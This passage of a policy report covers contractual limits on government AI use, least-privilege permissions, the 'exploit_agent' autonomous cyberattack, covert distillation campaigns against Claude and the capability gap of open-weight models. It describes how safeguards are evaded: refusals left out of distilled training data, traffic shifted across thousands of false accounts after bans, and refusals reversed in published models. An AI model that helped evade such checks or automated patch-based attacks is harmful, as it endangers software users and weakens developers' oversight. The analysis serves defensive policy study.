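Written terms may still restrain a government, because individuals within it can act on them. Its lawyers may refuse to approve an operation that breaks a term, and an official who wants to report an abuse can point to the clause. The department spent months trying to remove two bans that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, which suggests that such terms have some force, though it may also have feared that Anthropic would train later models to refuse the banned tasks.

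Training is the one safeguard that stays with a model on an isolated network, because the model can refuse requests without the company monitoring it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. But a government can test for such refusals before it accepts a model and choose one that refuses less. A contract combined with training can therefore slow a government down and give its critics evidence, but it can't reliably stop leaders determined to break the terms in secret.

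### Only the permissions a task needs

An agency can restrain its own staff more directly by limiting what each AI system is able to do. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, adapt a long-standing security rule called least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. They propose testing a system on realistic questions, studying its wrong answers and working out which permissions it would need to act on them. The candidates for removal are

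$$W \setminus R$$

where W is the set of permissions that the wrong answers need and R is the set that the right answer needs. Removing W without R blocks the mistakes but leaves the system able to do its job.

In one example, an analyst with a secret clearance asks an AI system to summarize 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking. The system could err by marking all of these lines top secret, marking them all unclassified, or including them without a marking. The right response is to leave them out of the summary, suggest a marking for each, and ask a qualified person to decide.

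Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the wrong answers would plausibly require. Removing two of these permissions is enough to block all three mistakes. The system can no longer write markings into the notes or use unmarked lines in a summary, but it can still read the notes and suggest markings. The agency doesn't have to remove all ten, because a mistake that needs several permissions fails if one is missing.

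This illustration was not tried on a real system, and it assumes that something outside the model enforces the permissions. Pistillo and colleagues designed the method to prevent harm caused by an AI system, not by a malicious official. A test that checks only for the system's mistakes could miss a correct answer to a harmful question.

The same limits can still prevent misuse. If a system for translating field reports has no access to phone records, nobody can use it to find out whom a journalist has called. Restricting the form of its answers, as with the low-bandwidth oracle, would narrow its uses further. These measures can help an agency control its staff, but they don't bind the people who set the permissions. A government that wants to watch its critics can connect the phone records unless a court or another independent body has to approve the change.

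## Models outside their developers' control: local copies and distillation

Contracts, filters and permission limits work only if someone other than the attacker controls how the model runs. An attacker who runs a local copy, on machines they own or rent, has that control. Local copies have already played a part in an attack. On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described "exploit_agent", a system that Google's analysts believe carried out the first cyberattack run from start to finish without a person.

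### An attack that begins with the repair

When a software maker publishes a patch, anyone can compare the program's code before and after for clues to the flaw, which remains in every copy that hasn't been updated. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that exploit_agent did this continuously for widely used programs. Its agents worked out what a patch had repaired, wrote an attack on the flaw and launched it. They used both frontier models (the most capable available) and models that ran locally.

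Investigators found the system's code and a server holding data from victims, which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. This is good evidence that someone used the system on real targets. The only evidence about who used it is Russian comments in the code, including a note about where to enter API keys. This evidence is weak because anyone can write comments in Russian. Google did not name a group or state.

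Whether this attack was the first depends on the definition. Miessler's public list already contained 25 attacks that AI ran on its own. Google's claim is narrower because it applies only to the whole sequence, from studying a flaw to breaking in. People still had to build the system and supply the keys.

Google also counted 22 zero-days in August 2026. These are flaws that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew about them. The monthly count was 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025. Chance would rarely produce such a jump, but the count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws. Skilled people may have found many of them by hand, and better detection may have caught more cases. Exploit_agent wouldn't add to the count when it works from a patch, because the maker must already know about the flaw.

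A large number of AI-written attacks can also include few that work. After vendors patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks appeared within days, but most of them didn't work.

Still, an open-weight model can now do the hardest part of the job. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. If a company takes ten days to install a patch, an attacker who needs three weeks to write an attack will be too late, but one who needs a day will have nine days to use it.

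A question-only system wouldn't have stopped exploit_agent, because its operators had built their own wrapper. An output filter or verified access might have kept them from using frontier models to write attacks, and isolated deployment would have blocked their access to those models entirely. In each case they could have tried a local model instead, with worse results if it was less capable. Faster patching would have helped whichever model they used. Ordinary monitoring might have helped too, since Google found that such tools are faster but less stealthy and leave plenty of traces.

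### Copying a model through its answers

Attackers can download a local model or steal one. A developer can also make one by distillation, using a strong model as a teacher and training a weaker one, the student, on its answers. In its basic form, the training lowers

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the question, y_t is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gave that token, given the question and the preceding tokens. A token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 once training has raised that probability to 0.9. After training on millions of answers, the student comes to write as the teacher would, including on questions that nobody asked the teacher.

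The formula doesn't include the teacher's parameters. The teacher's answers are enough, so making a model question-only doesn't protect it from copying. Distillation is a normal way for companies to make cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic calls it illicit when somebody does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

Distillation does not transfer most of the teacher's safeguards. The teacher's filters, account checks and monitors are separate software, which the student's developers never receive. The developers could copy the teacher's refusals, since these are also answers, but they can leave them out of the training data.

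Filtering dangerous answers doesn't fully solve this problem either. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation can help a student model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to the student learning general reasoning, which it can apply to any subject. That is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures for the effect, and it has a commercial reason to present copying as a danger to the public as well as to its business.

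### The Alibaba case

The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured came from operators it links to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Anthropic counted more than 151 million of their exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, or about 1.6 million a day. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to help train several versions of its Qwen models.

At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 false accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds. A busy programmer's coding agent can also send hundreds of requests a day, so a single account may not look suspicious. Anthropic therefore tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Stolen keys and resellers make replacement accounts easier to obtain.

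Anthropic's estimate of the campaign has grown. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators in June about nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. This period overlaps only partly with that of the earlier estimate, so either the copying accelerated or Anthropic later found more of it.

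Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* in June. It doesn't appear to have answered the September figures publicly either. Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said distillation is common across the industry and the accusation was meant to hold China back. The first point is true, but it doesn't address the false accounts. Tian isn't neutral, since Anthropic later accused SenseTime of training on Claude exchanges bought from data vendors. Anthropic isn't neutral either, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind its count.

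Anthropic makes similar accusations against other Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all of which publish open-weight models. Abilities copied from a closed model can therefore end up in a model that anyone can download.

The experience of Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, is some evidence that filters can obstruct distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu still produced an open-weight model that was good at hacking. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil the restricted Mythos models.

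It is unclear how much of that success came from copying. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for the model's strength is that Z.ai, which released its first language model in 2021, is very good at its work. Separating skill from copying would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and Anthropic reports no such comparison. If Interconnects is right, stopping distillation would delay the best Chinese models less than Anthropic's figures suggest.

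### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

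The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. It grows each day until a better open-weight model is released. If one were released every 90 days, always 64 days behind at launch, the average gap would be 109 days. Gaps measured on launch day therefore understate how far behind open-weight models usually are.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Raschka points out that companies may also have stronger models they haven't released.

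The best evidence on how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model had to carry out a whole attack. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than tasks. It estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026, reports that the gap has broadly held since July.

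| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months |
| General ability, December | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 6 months |
| Short hacking tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Simulated networks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Three new simulated networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 months |

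In October, Barry found a similar gap for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 percent on hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

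The December result gives a rough measure of the head start Anthropic gave defenders. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model on 7 April, and an open-weight model with hacking abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5 was available for download on 4 November. The gap was about seven months, near the short end of the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had expected. By then, maintainers hadn't patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. However, attacking AISI's simulated networks isn't the same as finding new flaws in real software, and neither model completed the hardest of those networks.

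Not everyone who can download such a model can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even at four bits per parameter, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. But in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year.

### Safeguards inside a published model

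Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can run their own copies, and the developer can't filter those copies' answers, monitor their use or ban users. Before publishing the model, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI says that users can often reverse this training easily. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's own tests of open-weight models.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring the ability in the first place. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The company compared the published model with a version trained with that material included, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

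| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, and an attacker who needs one working attack on any of several targets would barely notice the difference. AISI found the model comparable to Mythos 5 even with the cuts. An attacker could also choose DeepSeek's model, which scored higher.

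One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking and programming overlap. Knowledge of how a program handles memory is much of what a model needs to attack one, so a developer can't remove a model's hacking skill without ruining its programming skill. The method may work better for knowledge that ordinary tasks rarely require, such as how to alter a particular pathogen. Even then, a user could give the model the missing research papers.

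Moonshot's result is the only direct comparison for a model near the frontier, and it is hard to check because outsiders can test the published version but not the one without the cuts. Moonshot's figures also don't show how much further training would restore the lost ability. AISI thinks combining several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that none of them guarantees safety.

### What people gain from open models

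Many people want published models because they can run them outside the developer's control, which also makes the models hard to police. A hospital can run one on its own machines, so its patients' records never reach an AI company. Customers of online services can't be sure which companies receive their data. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days while the customers thought they were using Kimi.

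The provider of an open-weight model can't change or withdraw copies that people already have, so users don't face a shutdown like Fable 5's in June. Researchers can also examine and alter the parameters, which some safety research requires, including work by AISI's own staff.

Open-weight models also cost less. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Low prices help both criminals and small defenders, but the defenders probably need them more, since criminals can use stolen keys.

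Open-weight models can help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in during July 2026, as The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The network equipment maker Cisco has published open-weight models that look for flaws in code.

### Buying time or strengthening the targets

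Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, generalised from that defence, telling The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, called this overstated. He argued that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't, so developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities. One successful defence doesn't settle their disagreement, particularly since Hugging Face employs AI specialists and most hospitals don't.

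Their disagreement is largely about what defenders do with a delay. Suppose they repair a fixed share f of the remaining flaws every month, and attackers get a model that can exploit them after L months. Then

$$\text{share of flaws still open} = (1 - f)^L$$

If defenders repair 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month and have four months, 66 percent of the flaws are still open when the attackers get their model. Extending the delay to seven months lowers this to 48 percent. Doubling the repair rate instead lowers it to 41 percent, and doing both lowers it to 21 percent. If nobody repairs anything, all the flaws stay open however long the delay is.

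The example is invented, but it suggests that restricting models and strengthening targets are poor substitutes for each other. AISI recommends using the delay to strengthen targets, and repeats the advice of Britain's cybersecurity agency to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence.

The argument for putting most of the effort into defences is that the attackers who matter most can switch models. A skilled group can build a wrapper, obtain new accounts and run an open-weight model on rented servers, so a stricter filter at one company may only change which model the group uses. A patched server resists an attack from any of those models, and a bank's payment check works whether a person or an AI wrote the invoice. The argument is strong for abilities that open-weight models already have, but weaker for a new ability that only one or two closed models have, because even a skilled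 attacker may have to wait months to get it.

Policy doesn't yet cover the risks of open-weight models well. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web says it reportedly doesn't extend to open ones. An American rule might have little effect on the Chinese models anyway.

Delay also helps more against some harms than others. Developers can often repair a software flaw in days, so a few months could give them enough time if they had the staff. Developing a new vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment takes longer, and a software fix can't protect a dissident once a security service has compiled a file on them. There is a good case, particularly in biology, for withholding a dangerous ability even if an open-weight model will have it within a year, provided somebody uses the time to prepare.
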